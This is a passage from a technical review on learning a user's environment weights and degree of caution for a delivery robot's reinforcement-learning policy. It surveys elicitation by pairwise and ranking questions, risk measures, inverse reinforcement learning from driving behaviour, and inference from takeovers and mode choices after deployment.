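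Results were weaker in a second test, where people saw two runs and picked the one that better suited a described scenario, such as moving quietly at night. They picked the run made for that scenario 65% of the time when the weights came from groups of two, 59% for groups of five and 55% for single runs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The developer also has to decide whether to show the manager videos or numbers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers watch pairs of short robot movements, with each movement's return displayed above it, and choose between them. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the movement with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. Five volunteers are too few to show how common this is. But a manager who watches B cross an icy street may like its steady walk, and that preference would count as weight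 on ice under the Bradley-Terry formula. Showing only numbers avoids this confusion but hides anything the reward leaves out, such as where the robot lands when it falls.

### Rankings and plain language

A manager can also rank several policies from best to worst. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, compared this with pairwise questions. They fitted the answers with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each option's value and the uncertainty in that estimate. The model doesn't assume that value is a weighted sum, so for the robot it could represent rank weights, or a manager who stops worrying about ice once the return there reaches 35. However, the answers no longer reduce to three weights, and learning an unusual preference may take more answers.

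In their method, each new question introduces the option that, according to the model, is most likely to improve on the best so far. In the pairwise version, the user compares it with the previous winner. In the ranking version, the user inserts it into an ordered list. The researchers also added artificial answers in which a high score on every objective beats a low score on every objective. They initially built in the assumption that all objectives matter equally. This helped for the first few questions but hindered the model later, so they removed the assumption after five questions.

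With simulated users who had five objectives, ranking led to better choices than pairwise questions, especially when answers were noisy. The advantage mostly disappeared with fifty real participants, recruited online, who chose among job offers using a written description of what an imaginary person wanted. All the question types led to equally good jobs. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in one minute but only eight to ten ranking questions, yet more of them named ranking as their favorite. Sorting the offers into clusters, which the researchers had expected to be easiest, was the least popular.

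Their last test is the closest to the developer's problem. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam chose among 75 traffic-signal settings for a busy area. The 11 objectives were delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic, so the experts had to weigh one group of road users against another. One expert stopped after 8 ranking questions and 22 pairwise ones, and the other after 12 and 20. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise questions, and both preferred ranking. A test with two people can't show which method finds better settings, and nobody knew which setting was truly best for either expert.

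The manager might prefer to explain the problem in words. Hwang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn written instructions into weights. The similarity between ChatGPT's weights and the experts' ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 depending on the prompt, not far above the minimum for equal weights. But in the test with scenarios, people picked the intended run 60% of the time, the second-best result of any method. These results are from 2023, so current language models may do better. If the manager's description includes a comparison, such as that C is absurdly slow and B is acceptable, the developer can use it directly as the second inequality above, without asking a language model for a number.

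### When the user can't choose

Suppose the manager says, "I can't compare A and B." Developers commonly discard such answers, and Hwang and colleagues let people skip pairs they couldn't tell apart. But the manager may understand both policies and still be unable to choose, because one is much better on dry ground and the other on ice.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) allows a third answer for pairs that are equal or ambiguous, but the person answering is told the weights beforehand and judges by them. In the robot example, the question would be, "If ice counted for 0.4, which run would be better?" A developer can learn from the answers what a good run is on each objective, but not how much ice counts. The experiments also used a program in place of a person. With the reported settings, it judged 300 pairs under ten sets of weights in each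 round of feedback, giving 3,000 answers per round.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, separate "equally good" from "incomparable", which gives four possible answers. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score. Let $S$ be the sum of the differences between two options across all objectives, and $D$ a measure of how unequal those differences are. Then

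| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | $S/2$ |
| The second is better | $-S/2$ |
| Equally good | $a$ |
| Incomparable | $gD+b$ |

where $a$, $b$ and $g$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers.

A developer could put the weighted returns into this formula. For the manager in the example, moving from A to B changes the weighted return by −5.6 on dry ground, 2.0 on wet and 7.2 on ice. So $S$ is 3.6 and $D$, the square root of the summed squared distances from the average change, is 9.1. With $a=0.1$, $b=-1$ and $g=0.35$, the manager answers "incomparable" 55% of the time and "B" 37% of the time. If the weighted return rose by 1.2 on every ground, $S$ would still be 3.6 but $D$ would be 0, and the manager would answer "B" 79% of the time and "incomparable" 5%. An answer of "incomparable" therefore suggests that the manager gives weight both to ground where B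 is better and to ground where it is worse.

Drago and colleagues instead try to learn the objectives themselves from the answers. They prove that with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. A developer who knows the return on each ground avoids this difficulty but faces another. In the theory of choice behind the model, a person clearly prefers an option only when it is at least as good on every objective. The developer has already discarded policies that are worse on every ground, so a manager who followed that theory strictly would answer "incomparable" to every question and have no single set of weights for the developer to find.

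### Whose preferences did the studies measure?

Recent experiments suggest which questions people find easy. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work spent 21 minutes judging a simulated one-legged robot with each of two interfaces. They rated the interface that showed pairs as easier to use than the one that let them explore and compare groups. This is consistent with the results for groups in *Promptable Behaviors*, because a format can be harder to use and still yield more information per answer. In the user study of *CRED*, participants answered six questions per task about pairs of robot movements, and found its questions easier to evaluate and less demanding than those of the alternatives.

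But in these experiments, the researchers mostly told people what to want. Users of the groupwise interface had a rule for judging the robot, including a tiebreaker. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 online workers balanced realism against vivid color in magazine covers to match an editorial goal the researchers had set. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compared ways of demonstrating a changed policy, and its participants saw the points for each colored ball and each step onto lava. The job seekers in Zintgraf and colleagues' experiment followed a description of someone else.

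A known target lets researchers check the answers, just as known quantities did in the experiments on stated weights. It also removes the hardest part of the manager's task, which is deciding how bad it is for a robot to get stuck on ice. A manager may not have decided this before the first question, so early answers may differ from later ones because the manager's opinion has changed. The Bradley-Terry model would treat that difference as random error. Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant and are linear in the objectives, and they name both assumptions as limitations to relax in future work.

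A developer can test the assumption of linearity by offering the manager a coin toss between two policies. In the town where half the runs are on gravel and half on ice, policy D returns 80 on gravel and 40 on ice, and E does the reverse. A robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose between D and E returns 60 on average on both grounds. Under any fixed weights, its score is exactly halfway between those of D and E, so it can't beat both. But a manager with rank weights and a robustness degree of 1 gives it 60 and gives D and E 50 each. Mixtures with a parked robot wouldn't reveal this, because they shrink the returns on every ground by the same factor and don't change their order. If the manager prefers the coin toss to both D and E, no fixed weights can explain the choice, and more questions of the same kind will only make the developer more certain of the wrong weights.

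## How can a user's degree of caution be measured?

In the simplest case, a manager has rank weights and the only unknown is the robustness degree $k$. For the delivery robot, two comparisons are enough to choose among the three policies. A manager who prefers A to B has a $k$ below about 0.55 and should get A, one who prefers C to B has a $k$ above about 9.3 and should get C, and everyone else should get B.

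That range is too wide for a developer who wants to train a new policy for this manager, since $k=1$ and $k=5$ both lie inside it and lead to different training. The developer could narrow it with a question like this: "One robot returns 100 on nine streets out of ten and nothing on the tenth. Another returns the same amount on every street. How high must that amount be for the two robots to be equally good?" If each street gets the same number of runs, the uneven robot's score under User-Oriented Robustness (UOR) is $100\times0.9^{k+1}$, so the answer gives $k$ directly:

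| $k$ | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 5 | 9.3 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching constant return | 90 | 85 | 81 | 53 | 34 | 10 |

Small errors in the answer can change $k$ substantially. If a manager's true answer is 81, an error of five points in either direction gives a $k$ of 0.4 or 1.6 instead of 1.

The answer of 81 has another possible explanation. A manager might not use rank weights at all but care less about each extra point as the return rises, so that a return of $x$ is worth $\sqrt{x}$. This manager also answers 81, because $0.9\times\sqrt{100}=\sqrt{81}$. The two managers' answers stay equal whatever the share of bad streets is, but the developer can tell them apart by raising the return on the bad street from 0 to 50. The manager with $k=1$ then answers 90.5, while the other answers 94.2. If the developer wrongly assumed rank weights, the second manager's two answers would give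 a $k$ of 1 and a $k$ of 0.16, an inconsistency that wouldn't show up if the developer changed only the share of bad streets.

### Learning caution from actions

A developer could also watch what people do when they control a machine themselves. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, infer a person's caution this way. They assume that the person has a whole set of weights in mind and judges each option by whichever weights in the set make it look worst. For policies, this gives

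$$\rho(\pi)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\sum_i q_i\,J(\pi,p_i)$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set and each $q$ in it is a list of weights that sum to 1. Such a measure is called a coherent risk measure. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the true frequencies, the person maximizes the average return. If it contains every possible list of weights, the person cares only about the worst environment.

The spectral risk measures, including UOR, are also of this kind. For the delivery robot and $k=1$, the set contains all weights between 0.49 and 0.91 on dry ground, 0.0625 and 0.4375 on wet, and 0.0025 and 0.0975 on ice. For policy A, the worst weights in this set put as much as possible on ice and then on wet ground, and UOR gives it these weights. Fixed weights also fit the model, as a set with one member, so a developer who uses the model doesn't have to decide beforehand which kind of weight the manager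 has.

Singh and colleagues motivate the set with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the urn with known contents, whether red wins or black wins. A range of estimates for the unknown urn can explain both choices, while no single estimate can. Someone who thinks that urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and assumes the worst, expects only 40 winning balls there for either bet. A manager who doesn't know how often the streets freeze may reason the same way.

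Each action the person takes rules out part of the set. To see how, suppose the robot runs on dry ground 95% of the time and on ice 5% of the time, and the manager sets its speed $s$ between 0 and 1. Compared with the ideal speed for each ground, the robot loses $100(1-s)^2$ points on dry ground and $100s^2$ on ice. The manager chooses a speed of 0.7. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with every weight on ice from 0 to 1 as a possible member of the manager's set.
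2. Find the weights under which 0.7 would be the best speed. Here the only one is 0.3. (If there are several, take the one that gives the highest expected loss.)
3. Compute the expected loss with this weight, which is $0.7\times9+0.3\times49=21$.
4. Discard every weight under which a speed of 0.7 would lose more than 21 points. These are the weights above 0.3.
5. Repeat with the next action.

If the set had included a weight above 0.3, the manager would have chosen a lower speed. The choice doesn't rule out weights below 0.3, because they make ice less important and so are never the worst case at this speed. To rule out any of them, the developer needs a situation in which the robot does better on ice than on dry ground. Under fixed weights, this one choice would show that the weight on ice is exactly 0.3. Under rank weights, it would mean that $1-0.95^{k+1}=0.3$, so $k$ would be about 6.

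Singh and colleagues prove that the remaining set predicts the person's actions exactly, given infinitely many such observations that cover every situation. The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the losses curve upward, as in the example. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, the remaining set came close to the true one after about 20 observations.

The observer also has to know the losses. If they are unknown too, the method can only learn products of the weights and the quantities that make up the losses. This is again the problem of separating importance from probability, although Singh and colleagues recovered both approximately from 200 simulated observations.

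### The driving study

Singh and colleagues tested a version of the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, sped up, slowed down or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew about the four maneuvers but not their probabilities. They practised for one minute, drove for a second minute to provide training data, and drove for a third minute to test the predictions.

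The step-by-step method above doesn't work for driving, because an observer sees how the driver responds to the leading car's actual maneuver but not how they would have responded to other maneuvers. The researchers instead searched for both the set of weights and the importance of goals, such as keeping close, that made the driver's actions most probable. They assumed that drivers usually, but not always, choose the lowest-risk actions. This version isn't guaranteed to find the right set.

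One study compared the predictions of a model that accounts for drivers' caution with those of a model that assumes drivers care only about the average outcome. Accounting for caution reduced the error in the predicted distance between the cars for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22.0% and about 11% on average. It also reduced the error in the predicted relative speed for nine of the ten. The improvement was largest for the drivers who seemed most cautious. One of these drivers stayed about six car lengths behind the other car on average, compared with about three for a participant whose behavior both models predicted about equally well.

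For the driver who kept six lengths away, the inferred weight on the leading car slowing down ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the car slowed down only 30% of the time. Rank weights can't produce a range that excludes 0.3, because their set always includes the true frequencies. The driver may have thought that the car braked more often than it did, or may have especially disliked being behind a braking car. Either explanation is closer to a fixed weight than to a general dislike of bad outcomes, so a developer who fitted only $k$ to this driver would have missed it.

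The model made its worst errors for the same driver. At four points in the test, it did clearly worse than the average-outcome model. For example, it predicted earlier braking and less acceleration than actually occurred. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to overfitting and the small amount of training data, and note that all of them occurred when the cars were five or six lengths apart. When the cars were closer, the model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while the average-outcome model predicted that the gap would shrink further.

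Another driver's results are harder to interpret. The model gave little weight to the leading car slowing down and a wide range of weights to it speeding up. According to Singh and colleagues, this uncertainty explains why the driver often braked in advance. But someone who mainly worries that the car ahead will pull away has a reason to speed up. The inferred set improved the predictions for this driver by 13 or 14 percent, but it may not describe what the driver was worried about.

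The results carry over to the delivery robot only by analogy. The leading car's behavior changed every 1.5 seconds, whereas an environment stays the same for a whole run. The participants also controlled the car themselves. The manager of the delivery firm doesn't drive the robot, so the developer would have to observe some other decision, such as the choice of speed limit in the example. The researchers also told the participants what to aim for, and nobody could be hurt in a simulated collision.

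### Designing the questions

A developer who chooses the questions may learn a user's degree of caution faster than one who waits for the user's actions to reveal it. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start from a list of candidate risk attitudes, one of which is the person's own. In each round, the questioner sets the probabilities of several outcomes under two options, and the person picks one option. In the simplest case, the options are two uncertain losses. The method could be used in automated financial advice, and a developer could apply it to return profiles by describing imaginary robots to the user.

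Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates on the list, some question makes them choose differently. The question needs at least three possible outcomes. If every street returned either 0 or 100, managers with any $k$ would prefer the robot with fewer bad streets, so the developer would learn nothing about $k$ from their choices. With a third outcome, the developer can separate $k=1$ from $k=5$ by offering the uneven robot from the start of this section and a robot that returns 70 everywhere. A manager with $k=1$ scores the uneven robot at 81 and takes it, while a manager with $k=5$ scores it at 53 and takes the constant one.

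A single answer doesn't eliminate a candidate. Each candidate $\ell$ instead gets a share of the total confidence, which after $N$ questions is

$$Q_N(\ell)\propto\exp\left(-\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n(\ell)\right)$$

Here $\Phi_n(\ell)$ is the regret of the person's $n$-th choice according to candidate $\ell$, meaning how much worse the chosen option is than the better one if $\ell$ is the person's true attitude. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly regret reduces a candidate's share. Suppose $\lambda$ is 4, the developer divides returns by 100, and $k=1$ and $k=5$ start with equal shares. If the manager chooses the uneven robot, the regret is 0 for $k=1$ and 0.169 for $k=5$, so the share of $k=5$ falls from 50% to 34%. After five such choices, it is about 3%.

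Cheng and colleagues choose the next question so that each of two candidates would have high regret under the other's choice. They do this by maximizing the product of the two regrets. For $k=1$ and $k=5$, the best constant return to offer is 67, halfway between the two candidates' scores for the uneven robot. One version of the method uses only the two candidates with the largest shares. Another averages the product over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs with larger shares.

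In a simulation with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one. Both versions of the designed questions were much faster, and the version that used the top two candidates had a slight advantage. Learning took longer when the simulated person made sequences of decisions and the questioner also had to learn how much that person discounted the future. In that setting, averaging over all pairs gave more consistent results. Raising $\lambda$ speeds up the method but can make it settle on the wrong candidate. No real people took part, and Cheng and colleagues note that nobody will answer hundreds of questions.

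The simulated person also always chose the better option by their own measure. Cheng and colleagues think that basing the score on regret may make the method more tolerant of mistakes, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal options counts only slightly against a candidate. They didn't test this, and they limited each question to two options partly because people make more mistakes when they have more options. They also suggest a version that gives worse options a lower but positive chance of being chosen, much like the Bradley-Terry model.

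Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when the list of candidates omits the user's true level of caution. The candidates differed only in the level of a conditional value at risk, with 21 levels spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and the true level was 0.24. With designed questions, the method struggled at first but eventually settled on the closest available level. With random questions, it never settled. Cheng and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer designed questions, particularly those that average over all pairs. But 0.24 is exactly halfway between two listed levels, 0.22 and 0.26, so a method can reasonably fail to decide between them and shouldn't be strongly confident in either.

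An error of 0.02 in the level would do little harm, but a manager whose preferences have a different form is a bigger problem. If every candidate on the list is a value of $k$, the method will assign a $k$ even to someone with fixed weights on ice, and its confidence may approach 100%. The developer can guard against this by adding some fixed weights to the list or by checking whether the winning candidate predicts the answers to a few new questions.

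Cheng and colleagues also show that when the outcomes' values are known, a single question with enough outcomes and options can separate all the candidates. For each candidate, the question includes an option that ranks highest only under that candidate. As a small example, asking which of policies A, B and C is best divides all values of $k$ into three ranges.

### Do people have a stable degree of caution?

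So far, we have assumed that the manager has a single $k$ that the developer only needs to find. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, tested that kind of assumption by comparing several methods of measuring people's attitudes to risk. Different methods gave different results for how cautious the same person was, and even for who was more cautious than whom. Fitting a standard model of choice to the answers didn't remove the inconsistency, which was partly due to people using different strategies for different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a risk preference while they answer, instead of reporting one that they already have.

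Other results are more encouraging for some kinds of question. Frey and colleagues looked for common factors behind 39 measures of risk-taking. According to the summary in *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, a general factor explained about half the variation, and factors specific to particular areas of life explained the other half. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* puts the general factor's share at 61% of the explained variation. Among 109 people who retook the tests six months later, the two sets of scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.85. The seven specific factors included traffic, work, money and choices between lotteries.

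Some ways of measuring caution give more stable results than others. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* combined data on 358 measures. People's statements about how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do, were almost as stable over time as measures of personality. Measures based on behavior, such as choices between gambles, were considerably less stable.

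A $k$ inferred from choices between policies is a behavioral measure, so it is probably one of the less stable ones. Asking the manager, "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" would give a steadier answer, but nobody knows how to convert a 3 into a value of $k$. The specific factors are also a reason not to measure $k$ with questions about money, since a manager who gambles freely may be very careful about robots in the street.

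Some of the disagreement between methods may be noise. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* suggests, as rules of thumb, that a measure should correlate at 0.8 or more with itself when repeated, and that two measures of the same attitude should correlate at 0.5 or more with each other. If each of two questions correlates at only 0.5 with itself when repeated, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed 0.5, even if they measure the same thing. Averaging the answers to four such questions would raise the correlation on repetition to 0.8, provided that the errors are independent. But averaging can't correct an error shared by every question of the same type, so the developer should also vary the type of question.

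How much instability in the answers matters depends on the decision. If the manager says one day that a constant return of 70 matches the uneven robot, and another day says 50, the corresponding values of $k$ are 2.4 and 5.6. Both answers favor B, which is the best of the three policies for any answer from 34 to 85. But a developer training a new policy would have two quite different targets.

### Treating caution as random

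A manager's caution may really change from one week to the next. In *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness*, Li, Tong and Xu (2023) model people whom no single spectral risk measure describes. They let the spectrum, the function that gives worse outcomes more weight, depend on a random state. In their example, an investor takes more risks when the economy is doing well. If the developer knows how often each state occurs, the average score across states is a natural measure of what the person wants overall.

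This average is equal to the score under one fixed spectrum, the average of the spectra in the different states. Suppose the manager has $k=0$ in half of all weeks and $k=21$ in the other half, perhaps after hearing about an accident. The average spectrum is then

$$W(x)=0.5+11(1-x)^{21}$$

which doesn't match the one-number form for any $k$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed week, $k=0$ | **78.5** | 75.5 | 59.75 |
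| Anxious week, $k=21$ | 26.2 | 49.7 | **56.6** |
| Average | 52.4 | **62.6** | 58.2 |

B has the best average, even though the manager doesn't prefer it in any week, so it is a sensible compromise if the firm has to use one policy all year. But a developer who asked for the best policy in a single week would be told "A" or "C" and would train the wrong robot for half the year.

The developer can identify a manager with two moods by repeating the questions. A manager with a steady $k$ of 3 who sometimes makes mistakes would still usually choose B over A and B over C. The manager with two moods chooses B over A in only half the weeks and B over C in the other half. The developer has to ask in different weeks, because all the answers from one meeting would reflect the same mood.

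Li and colleagues narrow down a person's possible risk measures by asking the person to choose between pairs of options. In their example, the person's measure is a mixture of three conditional values at risk, and the questioner has to find the proportions, which are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each answer rules out the proportions that would have led to the opposite choice. After one randomly generated question, 62% of all possible mixtures remained, and after another, 44%.

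The respondent in this example was a formula that always answered according to the average measure, so its answers never contradicted each other. A person whose mood changed between questions could easily give answers that no mixture fits, leaving the method with none to choose from. So although the model can describe inconsistent people, its questions may not be able to measure their caution. Li and colleagues' alternative is to observe the person's state many times, estimate how often each state occurs, and allow a margin of error that shrinks as the observations accumulate. The developer would then have to measure the manager's caution repeatedly over many weeks.

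They also describe a way to learn a spectrum without assuming its form, using the values a person assigns to several uncertain outcomes, such as the premiums an insurer charges for different contracts. The method divides the ranks into equal steps and finds the step weights that best reproduce those values, while never giving worse outcomes less weight than better ones. For the robot, the developer could ask the manager which constant return would be as good as each of several uneven return profiles, then fit $W$ to the answers. This takes more questions than finding a single $k$, but it would show whether the one-number form suits the manager.

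## What can be learned from use after the policy is deployed?

Once the delivery robot is in use, the firm can gather evidence about the weights without questioning the manager. This evidence includes the log of the robot's runs, customer complaints, and the occasions when staff take control of the robot, switch it off or set its driving mode. No published study seems to have estimated weights over environments from such evidence. The research described here is about cars, a wheelchair and robot arms, and mostly concerns how the machine should move, so it applies to the weights only by analogy.

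A fixed weight combines how often an environment occurs with how much a unit of return there matters. The signals bear on different parts of that product:

| Signal | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Share of logged runs on each ground | Frequency, distorted by the jobs the manager holds back |
| Share of icy runs in which someone takes over or switches off | Importance, mixed with the effort of stepping in |
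| Total number of takeovers on ice | The product |
| One mode chosen for the whole year | The product |
| Mode chosen each morning from the forecast | Importance, if the manager believes the forecast |
| Mode chosen after seeing the ground | Neither |
| Number of complaints about ice | The product, but for customers |

### Ice goes missing from the log

The robot can't sense ice, so the developer has to match the log against weather records to count the runs on each type of ground. Even an accurate count covers only the jobs the robot was sent to do.

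Suppose the manager is nervous about ice and gives a human courier 40 of the 50 icy jobs in every thousand. The log contains the other 960 runs, and only ten of them are on ice, so ice makes up 5% of the jobs but only 1% of the log. If the developer weights each environment by its share of the log, policy A's lead over B grows from 3 points to 4.4. The next round of training will also give ice less weight. If that makes the robot worse on ice, the manager will call the courier more often, and ice will become even rarer in the log.

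Knowing the importance of ice doesn't solve this problem. For the manager who thinks a point of return on ice matters six times as much as one elsewhere, the correct weight on ice is 0.24, which makes B the better policy. Combining the same importance with the log's frequencies gives ice a weight of only 0.06, and A scores higher, 77.8 to 75.1. If the same manager had sent the robot out on every icy day, the log would have led to the right policy.

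The developer can correct the frequencies by counting jobs instead of runs. If the order book shows 50 icy jobs, each of the ten icy runs represents five jobs. But the manager probably sent the robot out on the mildest ice, so the logged returns will be too high. If the manager holds back every icy job, there are no runs to scale up. The right frequency also depends on what the manager would do with a better robot. If the courier would still do the icy jobs, 1% is the right frequency.

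Car owners are also selective about when they use automation. *How do drivers use automation?*, a survey of Tesla owners in the United States, sorted them into four groups by how they used Autopilot, including one that used it frequently in clear weather. A driver's route also limits what a developer can learn. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* that a commuter whose route has no sharp curves can't correct the car's driving on one.

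### A takeover as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behavior as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. To interpret an action, the developer has to specify what else the person could have done and how the robot would have behaved in each case. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue. The chance of switching it off is then

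$$P(\text{off})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[R_{\text{stop}}-R_{\text{go}}\right]}}$$

where $R_{\text{stop}}$ is the return if the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run and $R_{\text{go}}$ is the return if it continues. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with its reliability $\beta$, applied to a comparison that nobody asked for.

Both outcomes are on the same ground, so the weight on ice can't change which one is better. But stepping in takes effort, and the developer can use that effort as a common scale. Suppose a takeover would add $g$ points of return, each with importance $m$, and the effort costs the person as much as losing $c$ points on dry ground. Extending the formula gives

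$$P(\text{takeover})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(mg-c)}}$$

Let $g=10$, $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$. On dry ground, where $m=1$, the manager takes over in 27% of runs. On ice, a manager with $m=6$ takes over in 98% of runs, and one with $m=1$ takes over in 27%. Once the robot is on ice, the frequency of ice no longer affects the manager's decision, so takeovers can distinguish between managers whom ordinary comparisons between policies can't tell apart.

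However, the total number of takeovers is a misleading measure of importance. If the manager with $m=6$ sent the robot on all thousand jobs, there would be about 188 takeovers on dry ground and 49 on ice. A developer who relied on these totals would conclude that dry ground mattered most.

The developer can infer importance from takeover rates only if taking over requires the same effort, $c$, on every type of ground. If the manager has to cross the ice to reach the robot, $c$ might rise from 20 to 70. The takeover rate on ice would then fall to 27%, and the manager would seem to care no more about ice than about dry ground. The developer also has to know the gain from taking over, $g$. A simulator can estimate it, but people act on the gain they expect, which may differ from the simulator's estimate.

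Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set of options can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the manager switches the robot off, and the developer assumes the manager could have steered it with a joystick instead. The developer would infer that stopping was better than careful steering, when the manager may not have known about the joystick. If the manager did know, the decision to switch off is informative. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice".

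### Why people take over

Schwager and colleagues asked 17 commuters to drive with a system that controls a car's speed, and to record a spoken reason each time they corrected it. The drivers made 3,335 corrections over 4,334 kilometres, about one every 1.7 minutes. Counting each driver equally, personal preference explained 53.7% of the corrections. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic outside the system's scope, and 12.3% made up for wrong map or sensor data. So a developer who treated every correction as a preference would be wrong nearly half the time.

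A lack of corrections also doesn't always mean that the driver is satisfied. Thirteen of the 17 drivers said they were satisfied with the system in situations where they hadn't intervened, while three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. In earlier tests, people new to the system used it more cautiously and needed to get to know it before correcting it to suit their own style. A rise in takeovers during the robot's first months may therefore come from growing familiarity, even if the manager's weights haven't changed.

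Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ChairNav*, tuned an electric wheelchair's navigation using one person's takeovers. They recorded 1,117 takeovers in about five hours of driving. At first, 34% of takeovers corrected errors in following the planned path. A module that compensated for these errors reduced the share to 10%. In one recorded trial of each version on the same route, the wheelchair averaged 29.2 metres between takeovers before tuning and 57.4 metres after. But on another route, the tuned wheelchair needed a takeover about every 24 metres, so a takeover rate means little unless the conditions are known. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't separate the user's driving style from corrections of faults, and that they don't know how well the method would work for other users and environments.

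People may also step in for reasons that the formula above doesn't cover. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) observed eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had recently stalled or lost progress, but the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. Their corrections were also often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. On ice, for example, policy C moves slowly but has the best return of the three. An impatient manager might take over because the robot seems stuck, and the developer might wrongly conclude that C handles ice badly.

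Researchers also interpret takeovers in different ways. According to *UniIntervene++ (2026)*, one earlier system, Sirius, treats them as evidence of how much people trust the robot, while another, RLIF, penalizes the robot at the moment someone steps in. In the experiment in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions (2025)*, five students were told to intervene when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Only the last reason is clearly a personal preference.

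Learning from corrections can still please users. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive version of the speed controller with 43 people in a driving simulator. After each drive, the algorithm moved the start of each pedal correction earlier, because drivers react late. It then set the new speed halfway between the driver's and the system's, because drivers overreact. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with a correction active fell from 54.7% to 23.0%. Part of that fall was automatic, because the adaptive version remembered drivers' speed settings, which then no longer counted as corrections. Pedal corrections alone fell from 22.3% to 12.0% of driving time. Everyone tried the adaptive version second, so practice may also have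 contributed.

The system also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating to undo. The researchers suggest learning only from corrections that recur over several drives. They also cite earlier evidence that drivers consistently correct the car in a few specific curves rather than in all similar ones. A manager may likewise worry about one steep icy street, and a single weight for all ice would then be too coarse.

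These studies changed how a machine drives or moves, but none estimated how much its performance in one environment should matter relative to its performance in another.

### Modes and complaints

Suppose the robot has a fast mode, which runs policy A, and a cautious mode, which runs policy C. A manager who chooses the mode after seeing ice will pick the cautious one whatever the weight on ice, because C does better there than A. If the manager has to choose one mode for the whole year, the choice depends on the frequency and importance of each kind of ground. With the true frequencies and equal importance for dry and wet ground, the cautious mode is better only if a point on ice matters more than 9.3 times as much as a point elsewhere.

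A choice made each morning from the weather forecast is more informative. Suppose the forecast gives a chance $q$ of ice, with dry ground otherwise. The cautious mode gains 45 points on ice and loses 30 on dry ground, so the manager should switch to it when

$$45\,m\,q>30\,(1-q)$$

A manager with $m=6$ switches when the chance of ice exceeds 10%, and one with $m=1$ switches when it exceeds 40%. The developer can work out $m$ from the forecast at which the manager changes the mode. This is similar to asking which policy the manager would want if ice had a stated frequency, but here the manager actually faces the stated probability. The method fails if the manager distrusts the forecast, because someone who thinks it understates the risk of ice will also switch early.

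Some recent driving systems offer such settings. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user enter a number that controls the driving style, described mainly as aggressiveness. *Drive My Way* (2026) separates a driver's long-term preferences from short-term instructions about style. The delivery firm's developer would need to make the same distinction, since someone who picks the fast mode for one urgent parcel may not want it for the rest of the week.

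Complaints depend on both what people expect and what matters to them. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on how well it does compared with what they expected. Customers who expect a return of 40 on ice may complain when policy A gets 10. After a winter of falls, they may expect 10 and stop complaining, even though the falls matter to them as much as before. Customers may also weight the environments differently from the manager.

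### Has the user changed?

The manager's weights may change with experience. For instance, after a customer trips over the robot, the manager might prefer B to A for the first time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* describes the key challenge in tracking preferences as distinguishing a stable signal from passing noise. The order of the answers can help with this.

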